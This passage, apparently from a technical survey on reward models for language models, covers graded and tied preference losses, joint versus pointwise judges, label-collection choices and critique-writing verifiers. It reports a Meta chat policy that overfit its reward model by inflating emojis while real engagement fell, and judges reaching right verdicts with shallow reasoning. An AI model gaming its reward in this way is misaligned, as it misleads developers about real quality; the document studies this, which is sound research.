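The assumption may not hold for human annotators, because one who says "slightly better" may mean that the difference is small, even if everyone would notice it. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because they generated their labels from the scores of a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model in a way that made the assumption true. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response, most of the improvement over binary labels came from adding a third level for ties. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 82.4% to 85.8% with three levels and gained almost nothing from five.

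A second experiment gave weaker support. Replacing a quarter of the training pairs with ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by about one point for both models. On RewardBench, the effect of different shares of ties ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly two, with no clear pattern. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same score.

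*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three other methods, which change the loss according to the grade. The Llama 2 method subtracts a margin m from the gap d, giving −log σ(d − m), and one version sets m to 3, 2, 1 or 0 as the preference weakens. The method released with HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1. The third method uses soft labels from 0.95 down to 0.65. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the scores apart for a pair graded "significantly better".

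| Loss | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Loss multiplied by 3 | 0.807 | 0.054 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.219 | −0.032 |

With the margin, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores until it is well beyond 3. Multiplying the loss by three has the same effect as repeating the pair three times. With the soft label, training pulls the scores back together once the gap passes 2.94. It isn't obvious which of these treatments of the same judgment is right. Lambert notes that the Llama team dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

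Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. They propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. With three outcomes (better, tied, worse) and boundaries at ζ and −ζ, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(d - \zeta), \qquad P(\text{worse}) = \sigma(-d - \zeta)$$

and a tie takes the remainder. If ζ is 0.7 and the gap is 1, the model predicts "better" with probability 0.57, a tie with 0.27 and "worse" with 0.15. This three-outcome version is equivalent to a model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Liu and colleagues had rejected that model for reward training because the boundary needs tuning and further grades would need further boundaries. Learning the boundaries answers much of this objection, although training then needs a regularisation term to stop scores and boundaries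 from growing without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues report results that match or beat the hand-set methods, and predictions within one grade of the human label about 85% of the time. That is a lenient measure, since it counts a tie predicted as a slight preference as a success.

None of these methods restores the zero point, because they all depend only on the gap. Restoring it requires training data with labels of absolute quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a label of good, normal or bad to each response in a pair. The reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and training moves the probability towards 7–9 for good responses and towards 1–3 for bad ones. If both responses in a pair are bad, both get low ratings, even though one is preferred.

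In a role-play test, with general preference data added to the training set, this model picked the better response in 75.8% of pairs, compared with 75.3% for a Bradley–Terry model with a margin and 73.8% for one without. Its advantage over the margin model was larger when the test depended on absolute quality. The response it scored highest was rated better than "bad" for 59.3% of prompts, compared with 55.7% for the margin model. Adding the quality labels had mixed effects on general benchmarks, which the team attributes to noise in the labels, most of which an AI system had assigned.

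### Judges that read both responses

A joint comparison model can output one number s for the pair, and σ(s) is its predicted probability that the first response is better. Its loss is the same binary cross-entropy used for yes/no labels, with a label of 1 if the first response was preferred and 0 if the second was.

A joint model, which reads both responses together, can check them against each other, for instance by finding the line where two calculations diverge. It also avoids a restriction of separate scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferences must add up, so if X beats Y with log-odds of 0.2 and Y beats Z with log-odds of 1.0, X must beat Z with log-odds of 1.2. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a case in which they don't. In an illustrative version, X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y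 beats Z 73% of the time. If the data has equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.52 for X, 0.63 for Y and 0 for Z. A reward model with these scores ranks Y first, although most people prefer X to either alternative. A joint model can represent all three probabilities correctly.

The same freedom allows a joint model to pick X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which leaves best-of-N without a winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people's preferences aren't always transitive, so such a cycle may reflect real disagreement as well as error.

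A joint model's preference can also change when the responses swap places. Nie and colleagues put the better response in a random position during training, so that position doesn't predict the label. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance train a model to output "yes" or "no" to whether one response is better than the other. They put both orders of every pair in the same batch and add a penalty on the squared difference between the two probabilities. At test time they average the probabilities from the two orders, so two identical responses always get 0.5. If the model gives B a 0.8 chance of being better than C when B comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the result is 0.7.

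Xu and colleagues trained on 261,760 human comparisons and tested on an internal dataset and on one with unfamiliar prompts.

| Test data | Joint, first order | Joint, second order | Joint, averaged | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |

The joint model was more accurate than the pointwise model on both, and about as accurate on RewardBench. Averaging over the two response orders was more accurate than using the worse order on the unfamiliar prompts, but no more accurate than using the better one. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading both responses, because the joint model also kept its ordinary language-model output, while a traditional pointwise model has a new scalar head.

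The other difficulty is the number of model runs. Comparing all pairs among G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 runs, or G(G − 1) if each pair is compared in both orders. For 16 responses that is 120 or 240 runs, against 16 for a pointwise model. Xu and colleagues avoid this in policy training by comparing each new response with one fixed response to the same prompt, called an anchor. The reward is the probability of beating the anchor, so 16 responses need 32 runs in both orders. A pointwise model can also use an anchor, by subtracting the anchor's score from each response's score, which cancels the constant shared by all scores for that prompt.

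A reward of 0.5 means the response is as good as the anchor, which is informative only if the anchors are of similar quality across prompts. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues drew n samples from the starting policy and used a pointwise model to choose the best one as the anchor. The final policy's average benchmark score rose from 39.2 with a random sample as the anchor to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. Even using the worst of five samples gave a higher score than using a random one, at 40.1. They attribute this to consistency, since a random sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next. The differences are small, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

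### Pointwise scores for training, both kinds for evaluation

For Meta's CharacterFlywheel project, Nie and colleagues trained a pointwise and a joint reward model on preferences about which response was more engaging. Both models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pointwise model's scores guided reinforcement learning. To evaluate a new policy, the team calculated how often each reward model preferred the new policy's responses to the previous version's. A joint model suits this comparison well because there are only two responses per prompt.

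In one experiment, three annotators judged every pair. On pairs where all three agreed, the joint model matched them 72.9% of the time and the pointwise model 70.9%. Against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, they scored only 60.6% and 59.0%, barely better than before this training, so noise in single labels can hide most of what a reward model has learned. The comparisons also went out of date quickly. A pointwise model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of pairs from the latest batch of that data, but on only 56–58% of pairs from the next three batches.

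Nie and colleagues used two judges partly to guard against reward hacking. They reasoned that a policy trained on pointwise scores is less likely to also exploit the joint model's errors. But both judges learn from the same preferences, so they may share errors that come from the labels. If annotators favour longer responses or more emojis, for example, both judges can learn the same preference. The team therefore filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis.

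The project's clearest failure showed up as a gap between win rates on two sources of conversations. For version 12, the win rate rose to 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic. In a live test, a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged hardly changed. The policy had also begun to use many more emojis. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep win rates near 60% and below 65%. Because the warning came from the gap between traffic sources, the episode doesn't show whether a joint judge would have caught a policy that was exploiting a pointwise judge.

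## When pairwise labels do better than yes/no labels, and when they do not

Pairwise training cancels the effect of a prompt's difficulty, but it also discards any evidence from comparing responses to different prompts. Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on the dataset.

### What differencing removes and what it costs

Suppose a reward model can use only one feature of a response, its length in hundreds of words, and has to fit these four rewards:

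| Prompt | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.3 |

Within each prompt, an extra hundred words adds 0.1 to the reward. But a straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of −0.22 per hundred words, because the hard prompt has both longer responses and lower rewards. A model with this slope gives the worse response to each prompt a higher score. Fitting the reward differences within each prompt recovers the slope of 0.1.

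Now suppose that the prompts are equally difficult and that the reward is 0.1 per hundred words plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The responses are 100 and 110 words long for one prompt and 400 and 410 for the other. The true difference in reward within each prompt is 0.01, far smaller than the noise, so a slope estimated from these differences has a standard error of 1.0 per hundred words. The slope of a line fitted to all four points has a standard error of 0.03, because the fit also uses the comparison between prompts, which holds nearly all the evidence and is lost in differencing.

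Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this trade-off. In their setup, a dataset has several responses to each prompt, and every response has a numerical reward, such as a rating or a verifier's score. The reward has three parts:

$$r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x) + \text{noise}$$

The model can represent f, the part of the reward that depends on the response, but may be unable to represent b, a disturbance that depends only on the prompt. Value regression fits the model's scores to the rewards by minimising the squared error. Value difference regression takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the difference between their scores to the difference between their rewards, so b cancels. Lee and colleagues judge both methods by regret, which is the average reward lost by taking the response the model scores highest instead of the best one.

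They prove upper bounds on each method's error in predicting how responses to the same prompt differ, and these bounds also limit the regret. In the simplest case, the model is chosen from a finite list of candidates. The bound for regression on rewards then includes twice the squared error of the best candidate, and more data does not shrink this term, even if b causes all of the error. The bound for regression on differences has no such term. It also shrinks a term that grows with the size of the rewards. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses each, this term is divided by 1,000 in the bound for regression on rewards and by 8,000 in the bound for regression on differences. Both bounds include another term that shrinks only with the number of prompts, since more responses to old prompts reveal little about new ones.

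For linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of features, differencing again removes every error term that b causes. But the bounds also depend on how evenly the data covers the features. Regression on differences needs responses to the same prompt to differ in each feature that matters. If they rarely differ in a feature, its weight is estimated from only a few pairs and is noisy. Lee and colleagues give one example in which uneven coverage is arbitrarily worse for regression on differences, and another in which it is arbitrarily worse for regression on rewards. Neither bound is always lower, although a method can do better than its bound.

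A simulation tested the trade-off on 200 prompts with eight responses each. There were two types of response, and the better type varied by prompt. The data for each prompt contained mostly one type. The table shows the regret of regression on rewards minus the regret of regression on differences, so a positive number means differencing did better. The size of the disturbance is relative to the typical size of f.

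| Share of the rarer type | No disturbance | Disturbance 0.25 | Disturbance 0.5 | Disturbance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.000 | +0.0002 | +0.005 |

When one type makes up only 2% of responses, about 15% of prompts have both types among their eight responses. Regression on rewards still beats differencing by only 0.004 without a disturbance, and a small disturbance reverses the result. Differencing fails badly only in the top row, where no prompt has both types, so no comparison in the data can show which type is better. The responses there still differed in two irrelevant respects. So a policy that always makes the same mistake on a prompt produces no useful pairs for that prompt, however much its wording varies.

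Regression on differences did better in a test with real language-model responses, but only with many responses per prompt. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with three existing reward models. They fitted linear scorers to the Llama model's internal states on 800 of the prompts, then used each scorer to pick one of the 1,000 responses to each remaining prompt. With 64 or more scored responses per training prompt, regression on differences had reliably lower regret for all three reward models, and with 512 it cut regret by 10%, 13% and 24%. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in their loss. But preference datasets often have just two responses per prompt, and the experiment found no consistent advantage with so few.

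All of this concerns numerical rewards and squared loss, whereas human labels are usually yes/no answers or choices. Lee and colleagues come closest to the Bradley–Terry loss in a test where reward models guided a step-by-step search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear scorer, training on preferences between steps led to 16 correct answers out of 100, against 15 for regression on numerical values. With a small neural network, the results were 13 and 10. They ran each search once, so differences of one and three problems are very weak evidence that training on preferences works better.

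The cancellation itself does carry over to yes/no labels. Suppose the log-odds that a response is correct are f(x, y) + b(x), where b now measures how easy the prompt is, and suppose that exactly one of two independent responses is correct. The probability that it is the first one is

$$\frac{e^{f_1 + b}}{e^{f_1 + b} + e^{f_2 + b}} = \sigma(f_1 - f_2)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses therefore estimates f without estimating the difficulty of any prompt, whereas binary cross-entropy has to estimate both. A large language model that reads the prompt can probably judge difficulty fairly well, so the disturbance should distort its scores less than it distorts a linear scorer's. How much less has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the theory for squared loss.

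### Whether only the order of the scores matters

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry loss even when their labels are pairwise. In best-of-N, any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leads to the same pick. A reward model can therefore get the preference probabilities wrong and still be as useful as a perfect one if it ranks responses correctly, a property the paper calls order consistency.

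The argument holds for best-of-N but doesn't fully extend to reinforcement learning. Doubling every score preserves the order, but in the standard objective with a KL penalty, it has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β. Transformations that stretch the scale unevenly change the trained policy in less predictable ways.

Nobody observes the true order, only annotators' choices, so Sun and colleagues next connect the two. They assume that annotators choose correctly more often when the gap in quality is larger, and prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the annotators must also agree with the true order. However, to guarantee agreement with the true order on roughly 70% of pairs, one version of the theorem requires the model to match the annotators on 99.5% of pairs and the annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on almost all pairs. Reward models match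 annotators far less often. Those for Meta's chat characters agreed with even unanimous annotators on fewer than three-quarters of pairs. The theorem shows that learning the true order from annotators' choices is a coherent goal, but it offers little assurance about a model trained on ordinary human labels.

One alternative to Bradley–Terry is a plain classifier trained on individual responses, with the preferred response in each pair labeled 1 and the other 0. The log-odds of its prediction serve as the reward. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it also orders them correctly, so its error rate on pairs is at most the sum of its error rates on winners and losers. This limit tells us little when the responses are close in quality, because a classifier that is wrong about 50% of winners and 50% of losers has a limit of 100%.

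The last step links the classifier's score to the Bradley–Terry score. The classifier estimates the probability that a response wins, averaged over the rivals it might face. Sun and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of winning are at least

$$r_i - \log \mathbb{E}_j\big[e^{r_j}\big]$$

where r_i is the response's true score and j is a random rival. They treat the second term as a constant. The inequality alone doesn't prove that the classifier preserves the order, since it only gives a lower limit. But if every response faces rivals from the same distribution, a response with a higher true score does have a higher chance of winning, so the conclusion holds.

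In ordinary preference data, however, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so responses to easy prompts are compared with better alternatives than responses to hard prompts are. The table gives an invented example with two responses to each prompt.

| Prompt | True score | Chance of beating the other response to the same prompt | Chance of beating a random one of the other three responses |
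|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Hard | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

A classifier trained on same-prompt pairs learns how likely a response is to beat other responses to the same prompt. It can therefore rank a better response to a hard prompt above a worse response to an easy prompt, even when the first has a lower true score. The order within each prompt is still right, because all sampled responses to a prompt are compared against the same distribution of alternatives. This makes the classifier suitable for best-of-N selection, but not for filtering responses across prompts. A predicted probability of 0.5 means only that the response is about average for its prompt, so splitting pairs into separate yes and no labels doesn't give the scores the absolute zero point that real yes/no labels provide.

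The classifier also has to learn how easy each prompt is, which a Bradley–Terry model can ignore. For example, it may need to give a response with a true score of 2 a lower probability than one with a true score of 1 because the first answers an easier prompt. If it can't do this well, its errors may also affect how it orders responses to the same prompt, as in the example with response length.

### What happened in the simulations

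In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the classifier usually did better anyway. They generated responses with six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. They simulated the annotator with an existing reward model, adding random errors that were more common when two responses had similar rewards. They then trained small reward models on fixed numerical representations of the responses, used each one to select the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and scored the selected responses with the existing model's rewards, without the added errors.

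One experiment varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, using 40,000 comparisons each time. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but its performance fell faster as errors increased, and the classifiers did better above that level. At one fixed noise level, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. One classifier used the same kind of neural network as the Bradley–Terry model, so the two differed only in the loss. The other used decision trees, so it also differed in the learning method.

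The result is surprising because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula, choosing correctly with a probability equal to the sigmoid of the scaled reward gap. This should have favoured the Bradley–Terry loss, so the noise model is unlikely to explain the classifier's advantage. But small networks on fixed representations may behave differently from a language model whose weights all change in training, and the advantage may not hold with human annotators.

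Sun and colleagues also questioned the custom of comparing only responses to the same prompt. When they paired responses at random across prompts, both kinds of reward model chose better responses. They argue that responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In one worked example, annotators label only 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly because the responses are so close in quality. Cross-prompt pairing helped most when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and only a little when they were the best and worst of ten.

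Comparing across prompts also means that every response is compared with responses from one common distribution, as the classifier argument requires. But the prompt then predicts the label again, because a response to an easy prompt will usually win. The simulated annotator also had an advantage over people, because it only had to compare two numbers. It isn't clear that a person could say whether a good poem is better than a fair answer to a tax question, or that two people would agree.

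### Comparisons on human labels

Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, first tested how much accuracy they would lose without pairs. From each human comparison in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, they kept one response at random and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A model trained on these separate responses with binary cross-entropy was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in held-out pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as training went on and became marginal above 100,000 samples.

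The two models differ in their loss, and the binary model was also trained on only one response to each prompt, so the 3% combines both effects. Han and colleagues trained a third model with binary cross-entropy on both responses in every pair, which would separate the effects, but they give no figure for it.

Splitting pairs also makes binary training easier than it would be with real yes/no labels. For every prompt, the response that Han and colleagues kept had an even chance of being the preferred one, so the prompt didn't help predict the label. The classifiers in the simulations had the same advantage when trained on same-prompt pairs. Real correctness labels rarely have this balance. These experiments therefore show that binary cross-entropy can learn to rank responses about as well as the Bradley–Terry loss when labels are balanced within prompts, but not that separately collected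 yes/no labels are as good as comparisons.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the labels themselves. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which response was better and by how much. At least three people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar judgments, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged to no preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

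The ratings and preferences agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still preferred one overall 45.5% of the time. A yes/no label is coarser than a five-point scale, so it would miss more of these preferences. In early experiments, the team also converted ratings into preferences, but these pairs trained worse Bradley–Terry models than preferences collected directly.

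They then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
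| Regression, then Bradley–Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Models trained on ratings scored 1.5 points higher overall than those trained on plain preferences, although plain preferences did better on reasoning. Using the strength of each preference in the loss reduced the gap to 0.3 points, which is too small to favour either method. So ratings may have done better mainly because they recorded how good each response was, while the plain Bradley–Terry loss used only which response was preferred. The best model was trained on ratings first and then on preferences. It had more information than the others, so its score is evidence for collecting both kinds of label but does not show which is better.

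This comparison holds the prompts, responses and starting model fixed, but changes both the label and the loss. The preferences in Wang and colleagues' dataset are also more consistent than raw human choices typically are. Annotators agreed only moderately on the original preferences, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.88 after the team removed outlying judgments and uncertain pairs. For the helpfulness ratings, it was 0.79. Someone who collects only one judgment per pair would have much noisier labels.

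The RLBFF experiments used yes/no labels, and the scalar model trained only on helpfulness slightly outscored the Bradley–Terry model. But the scalar model's labels came from written comments, so the two models were trained on different kinds of human feedback as well as with different losses.

In image generation, neither pointwise nor pairwise training is consistently better. Pointwise training gave better images in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL* (2026), while pairwise training gave better ones in *ReinDriveGen* (2026).

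### Choosing which labels to collect

The choice depends mainly on what the scores are for and how the developer gets the responses. A developer can work through it in this order:

1. Decide whether the scores need an absolute meaning. To accept or reject single responses, or to filter a dataset across prompts, collect yes/no labels or ratings, on prompts like those the system will meet in use. Splitting comparisons into winners and losers is no substitute.

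2. Look for labels that cost almost nothing. If a program can check answers, label every response correct or incorrect. Where a prompt has both kinds of response, the developer can still make pairs later, train with each loss, and keep the model that ranks held-out responses to the same prompt better. If the labels are user reactions and each prompt has only one response, same-prompt pairs aren't possible. Binary training is then the natural choice, with a prompt-only classifier as the baseline.

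3. If people have to do the labelling and only the ranking within a prompt matters, count the responses per prompt. With two responses, a comparison usually reveals more than two yes/no labels. If 90% of responses deserve a yes, two yes/no labels will separate a random pair only 18% of the time. With eight responses the balance can shift. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, whereas eight yes/no labels settle 16 of those pairs if half the responses are good. Ratings may settle more pairs for the same number of judgments.

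4. Before paying for many comparisons, have several people judge a small sample. If they agree little more often than chance, the responses are probably too similar, and sampling from several different models may help more than buying more labels. When collecting comparisons, ask how strong each preference is. In the HelpSteer2 data, using this answer raised the overall score by 1.2 points without any extra pairs.

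5. If the scores have to rank responses to one prompt and also work across prompts, collect both kinds of label on at least some of the same responses. The developer can train on ratings first and comparisons second, or minimise a weighted sum of the two losses. Lee and colleagues chose the weight by testing how well each mixture predicted reward differences on held-out prompts. In their simulation, the mixture came close to the better method in every condition where the data contained both types of response. That test measures only ranking within prompts, so a developer who also needs a threshold should check its accuracy separately on labelled single responses.

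## Building a generative verifier that writes critiques

A scalar reward model has to produce its score in a single forward pass, whichever labels a developer collects, while a generative verifier can write out its reasoning first. GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has one version with a critique and one without, so comparing them can show what the critique adds.

### From a "Yes" token to a written critique

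In the simpler version, the verifier reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones, and the score is the probability of "Yes". If z_Yes and z_No are the network's raw outputs for the two words, and every other word has a negligible probability, then

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})$$

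This is still a binary classifier, with z_Yes − z_No in place of the score r. It learns from the same labels, minimises the same binary cross-entropy and needs about the same amount of computation. The main difference is that it keeps the language model's output layer.

In the other version, each training example also contains a critique v, which comes before the verdict. For a problem x and a solution y, the loss is

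$$L_{\text{verify}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}) \;-\; \log p(\text{verdict} \mid x, y, v)$$

where v_t is the critique's t-th token. If a critique has 100 tokens, then 100 of the 101 terms train the verifier to imitate the critique and one trains it to give the right verdict.

Response C from the earlier example shows how a critique helps. It splits 17 × 24 into 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and gets 340 + 58 = 398. Without a critique, a verifier has to compute 17 × 4, compare the result with 58 and reach a verdict in one pass. With a critique, it can take these steps one at a time. It first confirms that 17 × 20 is 340, then writes that 17 × 4 is 68. Because 68 is now in the text, the next step only has to compare it with 58. When the verifier reaches the final question, it has already written that the solution contains an error, so "No" is easy to predict.

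A critique can also miss the error. The sum 340 + 58 really is 398, so a critique that checks only the addition will find nothing wrong. Since the verifier samples its critiques at random, it may catch the mistake on one attempt and overlook it on the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample K critiques and average the resulting probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

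The verifier's final score is the average probability over several critiques, 32 by default. This method is called majority voting, although it doesn't count votes. Suppose that three critiques of response C lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, with the two high scores coming from critiques that checked only the addition. The average is 0.63, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the wrong answer. More critiques would make the average steadier. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of an average of 32 is only about 0.05. But the average settles on the verifier's typical score, which is still too high if most critiques overlook the same error.

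In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution to a competition problem simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. Their discriminative model gave the solution a 0.827 probability of being correct. The verifier's average was 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5 but far from 0, even though the printed critique identifies the line with the error. Both models were trained only on grade-school problems.

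GenRM also trains the verifier to solve problems. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{solve}}$$

where L_solve is the ordinary next-token loss on correct solutions and λ sets their weight. The idea is that learning to solve a problem helps the verifier check solutions to it, and the reverse. Incorrect solutions appear only as text to judge, so the verifier never learns to write them.

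### Where the critiques come from

People can write the training critiques, but this is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also had a language model write them for grade-school problems. Keeping only the critiques whose verdict matches the correctness label leaves many bad ones in the data, because a guess is right half the time. Suppose 40 of 100 critiques are sound and reach the right verdict, while the other 60 end in a guess. The filter keeps the 40 sound critiques and about 30 lucky guesses, so about 43% of the remaining critiques are unsound.

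To get better critiques, they gave the writer a reference solution, because errors are much easier to find with a correct solution alongside. Any model-written solution that reached the right answer could serve as the reference. They then filtered the critiques by verdict as before. The verifier itself is never given a reference solution, so its inputs are the same in training and in use. The method needs problems with known answers, which excludes most requests for advice or creative writing.

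### Other designs

For such requests, developers mostly have preference pairs, and they have several ways to combine these with critiques.

| Design | Responses read at once | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRM with critiques | One | Critique, then probability of "Yes" | Correctness labels, written critiques |
| CLoud | One | Critique, then a number | Preference pairs, critiques from a larger model |
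| Joint comparison | Two | Critique, then A or B | Preference pairs, sometimes human critiques |
| Principle-writing model | One or more | Principles, critique, then scores | Mainly preference labels |
| Reasoning judge | Usually two | Long reasoning, then a verdict | Mainly preference labels |

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, gave a scalar reward model the ability to write. Their model, CLoud, keeps the language model's output layer and adds a scalar head. It writes a critique of one response, and the head then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. Training has three steps:

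1. The model learns to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that also chose the preferred response in each pair.
2. The trained model writes its own critiques of all the responses, and these replace the larger model's critiques in the dataset.
3. The scalar head learns from the preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training continues to include the imitation loss, so that the model doesn't forget how to write critiques.

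The second step matters because, in use, the head receives critiques only from the model itself. When Ankner and colleagues skipped this step and trained the head on the larger model's critiques, the reward models were clearly less accurate. In best-of-16 selection, the win rate fell by 3.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 1.6 points with a 70-billion-parameter one.

A judge that takes both responses as input can critique them together and then output which is better, so it needs no scalar head.

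Principle-writing models write their judging criteria before they score responses. The main example is DeepSeek's 2025 generalist reward model, which, as Wu describes it, produces principles for its scoring and supports several scoring formats. For "What is 17 × 24?", such a model might give most weight to the right product and a little to clear working, then score each response on both. In the RLBFF method, the developer supplies the principle instead. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that developers can rarely choose principles in advance for open-ended tasks such as role-play, where what matters changes from one conversation to the next. A model that writes its own principles can adapt them to each case, but it can also write the wrong ones.

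Think-RM, RM-R1 and RRM, all from 2025, train judges with the methods used for reasoning models. The judge reasons at length before giving a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict is right. This stage needs no written critiques, so developers can use any preference dataset. But the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

### When only the verdict earns a reward

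Most of these judges, like the generative version of RLBFF, train with GRPO. Suppose a judge writes eight assessments of one pair, and five name the preferred response. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right assessment an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Every token in an assessment gets the same advantage, so if one of the five right assessments criticized something trivial and reached its verdict by chance, training reinforces its critique as strongly as one that found the real fault.

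Reaching the right answer by bad reasoning is seldom a problem in mathematics, because a wrong argument rarely produces the right number. But a choice between two responses is easy to guess, and Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they filtered critiques by verdict.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences in writing, and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. A critique counted as flawed if the two shared too few main points. Among right verdicts, 44% had flawed critiques for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. On competition mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed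 critiques.

These percentages treat the human critique as the standard. A judge that finds a real fault the annotator didn't mention counts as flawed, so the true rates may be lower. The team checked this measure on only 49 critiques it had labelled by hand. Gemini agreed with the label on 45 of them when it compared each critique with a human one, but on only 36 when asked directly whether the critique was correct. The smaller GPT-5 mini got only 24 right when asked directly.

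Training on verdicts alone can also make critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and measured rationale consistency, the share of those reasons that a judge's own list recovered, matching each reason at most once. Training on verdicts alone made the judge better at picking the preferred response but lowered its rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative writing, with different annotators, rationale consistency fell from 23.9% to 16.8%.

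The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other also rose, from 18% before training to 62% after. More of the reasons concerned only style, such as length or format. Wang, Liu and colleagues explain that checking evidence takes effort but barely affects a reward that depends only on the verdict, so training favours easier cues. They call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to pursue other goals later, and their evidence shows only that judges can reach right verdicts for poor reasons.

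### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

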